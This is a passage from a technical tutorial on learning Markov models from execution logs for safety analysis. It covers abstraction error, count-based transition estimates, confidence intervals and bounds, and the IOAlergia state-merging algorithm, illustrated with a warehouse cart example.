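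The coarser kinds are designed for finding good policies, but a safety analyst often needs to know about bad ones. Suppose some people near the cart are harder to avoid than others, so that "go" leads to a collision with probability 0.10 for some and 0.50 for the rest, while "slow" leads to one with probability 0.02 for everybody. The best action and its harm probability are the same in both situations, so an a* abstraction groups them. The minimum harm probability is still 0.50%, but the analyst can no longer use the model to work out how dangerous a careless driver is. A guarantee that covers all drivers requires the model kind or something close to it.

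### An average in place of a probability

If a grouping is not exact, the grouped state has no single true transition probability. The estimate averages over the hidden members of the group, with weights that depend on the behaviour policy.

Suppose the abstract state "near" covers two situations. In the main aisle, people face the cart and always step aside, so "go" never leads to a collision. At the packing benches, people have their backs to the cart, and "go" leads to a collision with probability 0.20. Drivers choose between the two routes, but the abstraction drops the cart's position, so both choices appear as "clear, go". The chance of meeting somebody is 0.2 on either route.

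Let w be the share of the recorded "near, go" decisions that took place at the benches. Out of N such decisions, wN carry a risk of 0.20 and the others carry none, so the expected number of collisions is 0.20wN. Dividing by N gives an estimated risk of 0.20w. In general, the estimated probability of moving from group g to group G under action a approaches

Σ_{s in g} w(s | a) · Σ_{s′ in G} P(s, a, s′),

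where w(s | a) is the share of the visits to g with action a in which the hidden state was s.

If the old drivers used both routes equally, w is 0.5. The estimated risk is 0.10, and the harm probability for always choosing "go" is 2.44%, as for the original cart. Now a new controller sends the cart past the benches so often that they account for 90% of the encounters. The risk becomes 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, and

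x(clear) = 0.2 × 0.18 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.18) = 0.036 / 0.836 = 4.3%.

The cart, the people and the warehouse are the same as before, but harm is almost twice as likely as the model predicts, a discrepancy called abstraction error. Depending on the route, the true probability of harm could be anywhere from 0% to 4.8%.

This error resembles the bias from the wet floor, where drivers chose their action based on something missing from the log. Here, the error arises even if a driver takes the same action in both situations, because policies differ in how often they reach each situation. Unlike the wet floor, the missing variable may well be in the raw log, in which case an analyst who dropped it, as with the cart's position, can put it back.

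More data from the old drivers will not reveal the problem if they picked a route at random for each trip. Every "near, go" in the abstracted traces then ends in a collision with probability 0.10, whatever happened before. A cart with only one kind of encounter and a risk of 0.10 would produce traces with exactly the same probabilities, so more runs would only make the estimate of 0.10 more precise. If the situation instead persists from one encounter to the next, earlier outcomes help to predict later ones, and a statistical test can detect that dependence.

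A model can also match the old drivers' accident rate perfectly and still be badly wrong about a new policy. The weights reproduce the average number of moves between groups per run. If every run eventually leaves the groups it passes through and ends in "done" or "collision", matching these averages is enough to give the right probability of ever reaching harm under the behaviour policy, however crude the grouping. The two-state model with "contact" and "no contact" didn't meet this condition, because finished carts stayed in "no contact" for ever.

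### Repeated visits are not independent

Hidden members also complicate the statistics. Outcomes of visits to a Markov state are independent draws from the same probabilities, but when a state groups several hidden members, the outcome of one visit can help predict the outcome of the next.

Starre and colleagues show this with a system that has only one action. Group A contains states 1 and 2, while B and C contain one state each. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, and for state 2 these are reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. If the system starts in state 1, its first exit from A goes to B with probability 0.6. Its second exit goes to B with probability

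0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the two exits were independent, both would go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 (the paper misprints this as 0.321). The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because an exit to B returns the system to state 1, from which the next exit again goes to B with probability 0.6.

Standard error bounds for counts assume independent samples, so an analyst cannot simply apply them here. Starre and colleagues use a bound for martingales instead. These are sequences in which each new error averages zero given everything so far, even if the samples depend on each other. For N visits to a group with a given action, and n groups in total, they find that the estimated probabilities differ from the weighted average by ε or more, summed over all next groups, with probability at most

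2^n · exp(−Nε²/8).

The corresponding bound for independent samples has Nε²/2 in the exponent, so the same guarantee takes roughly four times as many visits when the samples are dependent. The paper is about a program that chooses its own actions as it learns, but the dependence can arise in any log where a run returns to the same group.

The bound applies to the distance from the estimate to the average weighted by actual visits, so it covers only estimation error. With enough visits to "near, go", the analyst can be almost certain that the old drivers' average is 0.10, but the bound doesn't cover the difference between that average and the new controller's 0.18.

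### Grouping can ruin coverage

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a log can cover the original states well but the grouped states extremely badly. In their setting, a learner has to evaluate a new policy from a fixed dataset, and the system has so many states that hardly any occur twice. The learner has a set of candidate value functions, which give the expected total reward from each state, but each function gives the same value to every state in a group. The learner can then do no better in general than to treat each group as one state.

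The grouped model of Jia and colleagues uses the same kind of weighted average as above. They show that the amount of data needed depends on a concentrability coefficient computed in this grouped model, and that this coefficient can be far larger than the original one. In their example, runs last H steps, and a group contains two of the three possible states at each step. Under the new policy, the real system leaves this group for good within two steps. In the data, however, most visits to the group are to the state that stays in the group for one more step. In the grouped model, the new policy therefore stays in the group step after step.

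For runs of 20 steps, the grouped model gives the new policy at least a 2.7% probability of being in the group at the last step. At most about one in a million logged runs is in the group at that step. The learner would need millions of runs to learn what happens in a situation that the new policy never actually reaches. The original coefficient grows no faster than H³, while the grouped coefficient grows exponentially with H.

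Jia and colleagues prove that complete trajectories don't help in the worst case, even though they show how each situation came about. They convert the example into one with complete trajectories, and some problems still require exponentially many of them.

This result concerns evaluating a policy with very limited knowledge, and it uses a worst-case example. An analyst who can recognise the original states and count them separately knows more than the result assumes. Still, the result is a good reason to check coverage again after choosing the groups, using the visits that the new policy makes in the grouped model.

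### Refining an abstraction

Wang and colleagues let an algorithm search for missing predicates. Their method adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from software verification that starts with a very coarse model and splits states only when the coarseness causes a false alarm. It checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a given limit:

1. Turn the recorded traces into abstract ones, using only the predicates in the requirement.
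2. Learn a Markov chain from them and calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state.
3. If this is below the limit, stop and report the model. Otherwise, collect a set of paths to harm whose total probability in the model exceeds the limit.
4. Run the real system to test whether these paths are really that likely. If they are, report a violation.
5. If they are not, find the transition whose probability in the model most exceeds its frequency in the traces. Take the raw records in its starting state and separate those that were followed by this transition from those that were not.
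6. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its rule, a weighted sum of raw variables compared with a threshold, becomes a new predicate. Start again with the longer list.

One test case was a protocol for anonymous messaging, in which users pass messages to each other so that an eavesdropper cannot tell who wrote them. Harm means that the eavesdropper observes the true sender more than once. The algorithm selected, from 32 logged variables, a comparison that separates the last round of messages from the earlier ones. This distinction matters because a run can no longer end in harm if it reaches the last round before the eavesdropper has observed the true sender. For the largest version, with about two million states, the learned model had 6 states and gave a probability of harm of 0.088, against a true value of 0.086.

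Other results were less accurate. In one configuration of the water treatment plant, the algorithm produced 974 states after 20 rounds. It estimated the probability that a tank runs too low as 0.23, while long simulations gave 0.33. When Wang and colleagues kept the same predicates but learned from five times as many traces, the estimate rose to 0.30. So about two thirds of the gap was estimation error. The rest may be abstraction error, although some estimation error probably remains.

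The algorithm can miss this kind of mistake because it checks a model's prediction against the real system only when the model predicts a violation. Otherwise, it accepts the prediction that the system stays within its limit. In the experiments, this prediction was correct because the limit was 20% above the true probability. But if a model underestimates the probability of harm by a third, the algorithm could also accept a system that exceeds its limit.

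Step 4 requires new runs, so the method is not purely passive. An analyst with only a log could set aside some of the traces for this step. The method learns Markov chains, which have no actions, and Wang and colleagues leave MDPs to future work. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds MDPs from the execution logs of AI agents, using predicates from decision trees.

An analyst can easily apply the basic idea to an MDP by hand, by taking all the "near, go" records, separating those followed by a collision from the rest, and looking for a raw variable that distinguishes the two groups. If the log contains the cart's position, this comparison shows that every collision happened at the packing benches. But an analyst who tests 50 irrelevant variables, each at the usual 5% significance level, should expect two or three to look important by chance. The analyst therefore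 needs to confirm any new predicate on traces not used in the search.

### Letting a language model choose the groups

Predicates over numbers are little help when a log consists of text. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to group the records of an AI agent that tries to break into computers, a task known as penetration testing. Each exchange in these records consists of a command the agent types and the text the machine prints in response. The language model first proposes categories for the commands and responses in all runs, then merges categories that mean the same thing to produce a short list. Finally, it assigns every exchange a pair of categories, such as a check of the user's privileges that reveals something exploitable.

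The Alergia algorithm then learns a Markov chain from the abstract traces. It can keep two states with the same label separate if their futures differ, so the states can also capture some information about earlier steps that the categories leave out.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs on each of 12 vulnerable machines, with up to 20 exchanges per run. To test whether the learned chains were useful, they gave advice based on the chains to two much smaller language models, which attempted each machine five times. The most successful method of giving advice followed the chain during the attempt and suggested one action at a time.

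| Advice | Successes of the 8B model | Successes of the 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| most common successful path | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| one step at a time | 17 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

So the categories kept much of what matters for choosing the next command. The experiment did not test whether the chains' probabilities are accurate, and there is reason to doubt that they are accurate enough for safety analysis. One chain has 57 states, but twenty runs of at most 20 exchanges give at most 400 exchanges, or about seven visits per state on average.

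The language model also receives the whole run when it assigns the categories, so it may label a response "exploitable" because the agent went on to exploit it. A state should depend only on the past, and a label based on the outcome makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. An analyst can avoid this by giving the language model only the exchanges up to the one it is labelling. The chains that ATLAS learns also combine the agent's behaviour with the machine's responses, so they cannot be used to predict what a different agent would do. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest using IOAlergia to learn MDPs instead.

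### How fine the states should be

Each added predicate can reduce abstraction error, but it also spreads the same data over more states. If a log contains 1,000 "near, go" decisions and five more predicates each split them evenly, each state gets only about 31.

Whether a split is worthwhile depends on how different the two halves are and how much data there is. Suppose the collision risk of "go" is 0.09 in the main aisle and 0.11 at the benches, and the old drivers visited both equally. The new controller has 90% of its encounters at the benches, so its true risk is 0.108. With a single "near" state, the estimate settles at 0.10. With two states, the analyst can apply the new weights, but each estimate rests on half the data. The typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points, are:

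| "Near, go" decisions in the log | One state | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The coarse model is slightly better up to about 1,000 decisions, and the fine model is clearly better after that. The coarse model's error cannot fall below 0.8 points, however long the log. With the earlier risks of 0 and 0.20, the fine model is already better at 100 decisions, with a typical error of 5.1 points compared with 8.5 for the coarse model.

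Starre and colleagues find the same trade-off in their guarantees. The amount of data their program needs depends on the number of groups rather than the number of original states, but its performance guarantee includes a penalty for the grouping. The penalty grows with η, the number of groups and roughly the square of the number of steps. Such worst-case bounds are often too loose to determine which grouping to use. For four groups, ten steps and an η of 0.01, the basic term in the penalty is 1.8, which is uninformative for a probability because a probability can't exceed 1.

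Too few visits to a state is also an easier problem to notice than a state that mixes two situations. An analyst can see from the counts that a state has only 31 visits and report a wide interval, but the estimate for a mixed state can look precise. If an engineer expects a variable to affect the risk, it is therefore usually safer to keep it in the state and accept the wider interval, at least until there is enough data to show that the states it separates behave alike.

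## Estimating transition probabilities from counts

After fixing the states, an analyst can estimate the transition probabilities by counting. Suppose the warehouse has a log of 1,000 complete traces, each starting in "clear". The cart was in "clear" 1,221 times and in "near" 244 times. Near a person, drivers kept going 232 times, which led to 23 collisions. They slowed down only 12 times and had no collisions.

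Such counts are worth checking for consistency. Here, 221 encounters ended safely and returned the cart to "clear". Added to the 1,000 starts, these make 1,221 visits to that state. The 977 deliveries and 23 collisions account for all 1,000 endings.

| State and action | Visits | Next state | Count | Estimate | True value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear, go | 1,221 | near | 244 | 20.0% | 20% | 1.1 points |
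| near, go | 232 | collision | 23 | 9.9% | 10% | 2.0 points |
| near, slow | 12 | collision | 0 | 0% | 2% | 4.0 points |

Each estimate is a ratio of two counts. With N(s, a) for the number of times action a was taken in state s, and N(s, a, s′) for the number of times this led to s′,

P̂(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the recorded log most probable. The probability of the log is a product of policy factors and transition probabilities. The policy factors don't contain the transition probabilities, so they make no difference to the maximum. If p is the collision probability of "go" near a person, the only part of the product that depends on p is

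p²³ · (1 − p)²⁰⁹.

Taking the logarithm of the likelihood and setting its derivative to zero gives 23/p = 209/(1 − p), so p = 23/232. The same argument applies separately to each state-action pair, with any number of next states. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao, 2022) proves that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case, provided every state-action pair keeps recurring in the log and the behaviour policy's dependence on the past fades quickly enough.

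### How quickly the error shrinks

Each visit to "near" with "go" is like the toss of a biased coin. A single toss has variance p(1 − p), and the variances of n independent tosses add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate is therefore

√(p(1 − p) / n).

To halve the error, an analyst needs four times as many visits.

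The n in this formula is the number of times that action was taken in that state, not the number of traces. The three rows of the table have different counts, so the same log of 1,000 traces gives errors of 1.1, 2.0 and 4.0 percentage points. Another 3,000 traces from the same drivers would roughly halve all three errors, but 3,000 traces from drivers who never slow down would leave the error for "slow" at 4.0 points.

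The square-root rule is also a poor guide when the expected number of events is below one. With 12 visits and a true rate of 2%, the log contains 0.24 collisions on average. The estimate is either 0 or at least 1/12 = 8.3%, so it cannot be close to 2%. *A sharp estimate of the binomial mean absolute deviation with applications* describes a separate "linear" regime for probabilities near 0 or 1. For "slow", the average absolute error is 2p(1 − p)¹², or 3.1 percentage points. This error is roughly proportional to p when p is very small.

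### Twelve encounters without a collision

The estimated collision probability for "slow" is 0 because that value makes the 12 safe encounters most probable. This is weak evidence that slowing down is perfectly safe, since with a true collision rate of 2% the chance of seeing no collision in 12 encounters is still 0.98¹² ≈ 78%. The textbook error bar, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), does not show this uncertainty because its width is zero when the estimate p̂ is 0.

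Analysts often avoid zeros by smoothing, which means adding a small number to every count. Add-one smoothing counts one imaginary collision and one imaginary safe encounter:

(0 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 1/14 = 7.1%.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to estimate transition probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express beliefs about probabilities that add up to 1. The analyst chooses the distribution's starting parameters and then adds the observed counts to them. If all parameters start at 1, every collision probability between 0 and 100% is equally plausible before the counts are added, and the average of the updated distribution is the add-one estimate.

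Add-one smoothing amounts to a prior belief that half of all encounters end in a collision, which is strange for a cart. With only 12 encounters, the prior largely determines the estimate. Adding 0.5 to each count instead of 1 gives 3.8%. An engineer with good reason to expect a 2% risk could give that opinion the weight of 50 encounters, adding 1 collision and 49 safe encounters to get 1/62, or 1.6%. For "go", which has 232 visits, add-one smoothing only moves the estimate from 9.9% to 10.3%.

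Add-one smoothing can lower a risk estimate simply because the states are divided more finely. Suppose an analyst splits "clear" into 19 finer states, any of which could follow an encounter. Smoothing now adds 1 to each of 20 counts, and the estimated risk of "slow" falls from 7.1% to 1/32, or 3.1%, although there is no new evidence about collisions.

Smoothing can also give impossible transitions a positive probability. Applied across all four of the cart's states, it would give "slow" a 6.25% chance of leading directly to "done". *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a Markov chain from the traces of AI agents and warns of approaching danger. To avoid this problem, the system adds 1 only to the counts of transitions that domain rules allow, so a crashed car, for example, cannot go on to reach its destination.

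An upper confidence limit addresses a different question: how high could the true risk be without making this log very surprising? If p is the risk, the probability of 12 safe encounters in a row is (1 − p)¹². Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%.

If the true risk were above 22%, a log this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. The 22% is a 95% upper confidence limit, not an estimate of the risk. If many logs were recorded the same way and a limit computed from each, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the true risk. Saying that the risk is below 22% with probability 95% would again require a belief about the risk before seeing the data.

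So the same 12 encounters in the log give 0, 7.1% or 22%, depending on the method. The 22% is the figure to report in a safety argument, because only it comes with a guarantee. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, makes the same distinction between smoothed estimates and confidence intervals. Both converge to the true probabilities as visits accumulate, but only the intervals give a statistical guarantee after a finite number of visits.

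### Three kinds of interval

An analyst usually wants limits on both sides, with a total failure probability δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval:

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on the number of visits n and the error probability δ, so an analyst can calculate how many visits a given precision requires before seeing any outcomes. A precision of ±1 percentage point at δ = 0.05 requires 18,445 visits. Because the formula must hold even at p = 0.5, where estimates vary most, the interval is wider than necessary for rare events. With 18,445 visits and a rate near 2%, a binomial interval would be only about ±0.2 points.

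The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact binomial interval, is designed for counts. After k events in n visits, its limits solve two equations:

- The lower limit is the p for which k or more events have probability δ/2.
- The upper limit is the p for which k or fewer events have probability δ/2.

The lower limit is 0 if k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k = n. Statistical software computes the other limits from the beta distribution. The interval is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. The probability that it contains the true value is often higher than the stated confidence level.

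| 95% interval for | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| clear, go → near | 16.1–23.9% | 17.8–22.3% |
| near, go → collision | 1.0–18.8% | 6.4–14.5% |
| near, slow → collision | 0–39.2% | 0–26.5% |

The upper limit for "slow" is 26.5% here instead of 22% because, in a two-sided interval, half of the 5% failure probability goes to the lower limit. An analyst who needs only an upper limit can use the whole 5% for it, but should decide this before looking at the counts.

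Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared confidence intervals for use in model checking and found that Clopper–Pearson is narrowest for probabilities close to 0 or 1, where most harm probabilities lie. They prefer the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction for probabilities near one half. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also recommends this interval over looser bounds.

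The third option, a bound published by Tsachy Weissman and colleagues in 2003, covers all next states at once. If an action has k possible next states, then

P( Σ_s′ |P̂(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)| ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−nε²/2).

The sum of the errors is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. The empty set and the set of all next states have known probabilities, which leaves 2^k − 2 sets to consider. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each set and adding the failure probabilities gives the bound.

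With two next states, as in every row of the cart's table, the Weissman bound is equivalent to Hoeffding's interval, but the two differ when there are many next states. For an action with ten possible next states and 200 visits, at δ = 0.05, the Weissman bound limits the summed error to 0.315, so the probability of any set of next states is off by at most 15.8 points. Ten separate Hoeffding intervals, each with a tenth of the failure probability, limit each error to 12.2 points. They are tighter for a single next state, but the errors for a set of five could add up to 61 points.

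The Weissman bound is useful when the analyst doesn't know in advance which next states will be dangerous. If the dangerous set is fixed beforehand, it is better to count visits to the whole set as one event and use Clopper–Pearson.

All three methods assume that outcomes are independent and come from a fixed distribution. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) derives the independence from the Markov property, which lets an analyst treat each visit in a trace as a separate experiment. The intervals can be too narrow if one state covers different situations or if the cart changes halfway through the log.

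### Sharing out the failure probability

A guarantee about a model requires all of its many intervals to hold. If each fails with probability 5%, the probability that at least one fails is generally higher. The usual remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, even if the failures are related. Allowing each of m intervals a failure probability of δ/m therefore keeps the total at or below δ.

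*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) divides δ by the number of combinations of state, action and next state. The cart has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations, but most need no interval. The dummy actions in "done" and "collision" each have a single next state. Where an action has two possible next states, one interval is enough, as Meggendorfer and colleagues point out, because bounds on the collision probability also bound the probability of returning to "clear". The cart therefore needs only three intervals.

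Sharing δ = 0.05 among three intervals raises the upper limit for "slow" from 26.5% to 32.9%, and sharing it among 32 raises the limit to 44.9%. With plenty of data, sharing δ widens an interval much less. For example, sharing it among three intervals widens the one for "go" near a person from 6.4–14.5% to 5.8–15.6%.

The shares need not be equal. Giving 3% to "slow" and 1% to each of the others lowers the upper limit for "slow" to 29.5% and raises the one for "go" only to 16.0%. But the analyst has to choose the shares before seeing the outcomes, because otherwise the choice could favour whichever interval happened to look good.

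### When the outcomes affect the number of visits

These formulas also treat the number of visits as fixed in advance, but in a log it depends on what happened, which can bias the estimates. For example, if a company stops recording after the first collision and the drivers always choose "go", the log contains one collision in N encounters, so the estimated risk is 1/N. Over many such logs, this estimate averages 25.6% when the true risk is 10%.

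A similar bias appears if an analyst computes the proportion of encounters that end in collision separately for each run and averages over all runs with an encounter. Collisions end runs, so they tend to fall in runs with few encounters, where each collision counts for more. For a driver who always goes, the average is 11.0%. Adding up the counts over all runs before dividing removes almost all of this bias.

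In the log of 1,000 traces, the remaining dependence is weak. A safe encounter is followed by about 0.24 further encounters in the same run on average, and a collision is followed by none. Ordinary intervals are a reasonable approximation, but a strict guarantee requires one of three corrections.

One approach is to set a limit m in advance and use only the first m visits to each state-action pair, as in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008). This wastes data if m is too low, and gives no confidence interval for pairs with fewer than m visits.

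The second is to allow for every possible number of visits by dividing δ among them. The error bound of Banerjee and colleagues includes an extra factor equal to the length of the log for this purpose. Allowing for any count up to 1,000 widens the Hoeffding interval for "go" from ±8.9 to ±15.1 points.

The third is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, however many visits there turn out to be. One version compares each candidate value q with a running prediction, such as the add-one estimate from the earlier visits. For the 12 safe encounters with "slow", the running prediction gave safety the probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 12/13, which multiply to 1/13. A candidate q gives the same outcomes the probability (1 − q)¹². If q is the true risk, the ratio of the first number to the second has a probability of at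 most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the analyst can therefore rule out every q for which

(1/13) / (1 − q)¹² > 20,

which means every q above 37%. For "go", the same method leaves a range from 4.5% to about 18%.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, recommend confidence sequences for programs that keep collecting data until their intervals are narrow enough. Many existing tools instead recompute an ordinary interval each time, with the full 5% failure probability. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this can break the guarantee. If the failure probability δ is small enough, there are true probabilities that such intervals are certain to exclude eventually if data collection never stops. They could not find a case where the tools based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably failed in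 practice, because that interval is so wide. The same problem affects a finished log if somebody ended the recording when the figures looked good.

### What rare events cost

The upper limit after n visits without an event, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation gives a quick estimate of how much data a safety claim needs. In the warehouse, only 12 encounters per 1,000 traces involve slowing down.

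| Claim about "slow", at 95% confidence | Visits needed, if none ends in a collision | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| risk below 10% | 29 | 2,400 |
| risk below 5% | 59 | 4,900 |
| risk below 1% | 299 | 25,000 |
| risk below 0.1% | 2,995 | 250,000 |

These are minimum figures, because one collision raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. The cart's true risk is 2%, well below 5%, but the cart has only a 30% chance of completing 59 visits without a collision. Supporting the 5% claim takes 93 visits if there is one collision and 124 if there are two. The 1% and 0.1% claims are false for this cart, so more data would eventually refute them.

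Measuring a small risk takes far more data than showing that it is below a generous limit. The typical error as a fraction of p is roughly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events, so measuring any rare risk to within about 10% of its value takes around 100 events. For "slow", this means 4,900 visits, or about 400,000 traces from these drivers. Drivers who always slow down would supply as many visits in about 20,000 traces.

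Researchers often use far fewer traces than a formal guarantee requires. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues wanted to test whether the warnings were useful, so they learned each of their driving models from 30 traces, which they describe as well below that requirement. If a state occurs once in each of 30 traces and nothing goes wrong, the risk in that state could still be almost 10%.

### Transitions that never occur

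The same reasoning applies to transitions missing from the table. In 1,221 departures from "clear", the cart never went straight to "collision", for instance by hitting somebody who stepped out from behind a shelf. The table gives this transition a probability of 0, but we can only conclude from the log, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 0.25%. That bound is half the 0.50% probability of harm for drivers who always slow down, so it is not negligible.

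When the probability of harm is measured over unlimited time, even a tiny probability at each step can matter a great deal. The model assumes that a cart in "done" stays there safely forever. If a cart parked indefinitely instead had a one-in-a-million chance of rolling into somebody at each step, it would eventually do so with probability 1. Kueffner and colleagues make the same point with a coin that has only shown tails. The probability of eventually getting heads is 0 if heads is impossible and 1 otherwise, and no finite run of tails can show which.

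An analyst needs outside knowledge to set a transition probability to zero. One kind is a list of the possible next states, based on physics or the system's design. For example, a mechanical lock on the wheels could justify treating the "done" state as permanent. The other kind is a minimum probability for any transition that can happen. If an engineer could show that slowing down either never leads to a collision or does so at least 1% of the time, 299 safe encounters would be enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that it never does. With only 12 safe encounters, the minimum would have to be about 22% to support the same conclusion.

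A minimum probability is hard to justify for accidents. Kueffner and colleagues note that a minimum may be available for chemical reactions, where bounds on the rates are typically known, but that error rates often have no obvious lower bound. Where neither kind of knowledge is available, the analyst should keep the transition in the model and give it an interval from 0 to the upper limit from the counts.

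## Learning the states by merging similar histories

Counting requires known states, but a label such as "near" may cover several states with different risks, for instance before and after a first encounter. IOAlergia infers the states from histories. A history is the sequence of labels and actions from the start of a trace up to some point. The algorithm first treats every history as a separate state, then merges those whose recorded futures are similar.

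### The prefix tree

IOAlergia first arranges the traces in a prefix tree. Each node stands for one history and records that history's last label and how often each action led to each next label. Traces that begin the same way share nodes. Sharing them is safe in a deterministic labelled MDP, where the same history always leads to the same state.

The log of 1,000 warehouse traces could give a tree that begins like this:

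| History | What happened next |
|---|---|
| clear | go: near 200, done 800 |
| clear, go, near | go: collision 19, clear 171; slow: clear 10 |
| clear, go, near, go, clear | go: near 34, done 137 |
| clear, go, near, slow, clear | go: near 2, done 8 |
| clear, go, near, go, clear, go, near | go: collision 3, clear 29; slow: clear 2 |

The tree has 24 nodes, although the cart has only four states. The counts shrink quickly with depth. 200 runs reach a first encounter, but only 34 reach a second one after the driver kept going at the first. If an unavailable action produced an error message, IOAlergia records the error at the current node instead of adding a new node.

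### Red and blue nodes

The algorithm then works through the tree from the root, marking nodes red if they are confirmed states of the final model and blue if they are candidates.

1. Colour the root red and its immediate successors blue.
2. Take the first blue node in alphabetical order of histories and compare it with the red nodes.
3. If it is compatible with a red node, merge it into that node.
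4. If it is compatible with none of them, colour it red. It becomes a new state.
5. Colour blue any immediate successor of a red node that is not red itself, and return to step 2.
6. When no blue nodes are left, turn the counts into probabilities.

In the cart's tree, the first candidates are "done" and "near". No red node has either label yet, so both become red. The next candidate is the history "clear, go, near, go, clear", in which the cart is moving again after one safe encounter. The root is the only red node with the same label, so the algorithm has to decide whether a cart that has already met somebody behaves like one that has just set off.

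### The compatibility test

Suppose an action was taken n₁ times after one history and n₂ times after the other, and led to a particular label f₁ and f₂ times. Mao and colleagues treat the two frequencies as compatible if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

The analyst chooses ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.05, the last factor is 1.358. The right-hand side is the sum of the half-widths of two Hoeffding intervals, each with failure probability ε, so two frequencies are compatible exactly when their intervals overlap.

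For the cart, "go" led to "near" in 200 of 1,000 cases from the root and in 34 of 171 from the candidate. The frequencies differ by 0.001, which is within the limit of 0.147, so they pass. The algorithm makes the same comparison for every action and every label, then repeats the test on each pair of matching successors. At the first encounter, "go" led to 19 collisions in 190 cases, and at the second to 3 in 32. These pass too, and the test continues to the ends of the branches. If any comparison fails, the algorithm does not merge the two histories.

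The recursion is needed because two states may differ only in later steps. If people become careful after meeting the cart, the two "clear" nodes still have the same chance of leading to "near". They differ only in the collision frequencies one step after that.

### Merging, folding and normalising

The algorithm merges the candidate into the root by redirecting the arrow that led to the candidate. A safe "go" in "near" now leads back to the root, forming a loop. The algorithm then folds the candidate's successors into the root's, adding 34 to the 200 and 137 to the 800, and continues down the branch in the same way.

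The next candidate, the "collision" node, becomes red because its label is new. The branch that follows "slow" then passes the test and merges into the root as well. Four nodes remain, with 1,221 departures from "clear", 232 uses of "go" near a person and 12 of "slow". Dividing the counts gives 20.0%, 9.9% and 0%, the same estimates an analyst who knew the four states would get.

IOAlergia makes all its comparisons on an unmodified copy of the original tree. Using the merged counts would provide more data for each comparison, but von Berg and Aichernig note that it would violate the statistical test's assumption that samples are independent. Each comparison therefore uses only the visits to single histories, which may be few even in a long log.

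### A dangerous merge

In a busier warehouse, suppose people really do learn from a first encounter. After the history that ends in a first encounter, the log contains 100 uses of "go" and 10 collisions. After the one that ends in a second encounter, it contains 50 uses and one collision. The frequencies are 0.10 and 0.02, a difference of 0.08. At ε = 0.05, the limit is

(0.100 + 0.141) × 1.358 = 0.33.

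The histories therefore merge if the rest of the test also passes. The learned model then has a single "near" state with a collision risk of 11/150, or 7.3%. If the two observed frequencies are right, this is more than a quarter below the true risk at a first encounter and more than three times the true risk at a second. The model also can't show that slowing down matters most at the first encounter.

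Merging is defensible on this evidence, since an ordinary test for comparing two proportions would not separate 10/100 from 1/50 at the 5% level either. With equal numbers of visits, though, the ordinary test would separate observed frequencies of 10% and 2% after roughly 70 visits to each history, whereas the Hoeffding limit falls below 0.08 only after about 1,153. The Hoeffding test needs more visits because its intervals are wide for rare events and because it adds the two margins together, as if both estimates were off by the full amount in opposite directions.

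Even 1,153 visits are enough only if the *observed* gap is at least 0.08. If the true risks are 0.10 and 0.02, the observed gap is below 0.08 in about half of all logs of that size. Detecting the difference 95% of the time takes about 1,660 visits to each.

In the original warehouse, second encounters are much rarer than first ones. Per 1,000 traces, the tree has 190 uses of "go" at a first encounter and 32 at the second encounter that follows it. At those rates, it would take about 18,000 traces for an observed gap of 0.08 to keep the histories from being merged.

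With few visits, the compatibility test can miss even a complete difference between two histories. If an event always follows one history and never follows the other, the frequencies differ by 1, but the limit at ε = 0.05 stays above 1 until each history has eight visits. Mao and colleagues write that two states cannot be compatible if an action works in one and always produces an error in the other, but under their formula this is true only once there are enough visits.

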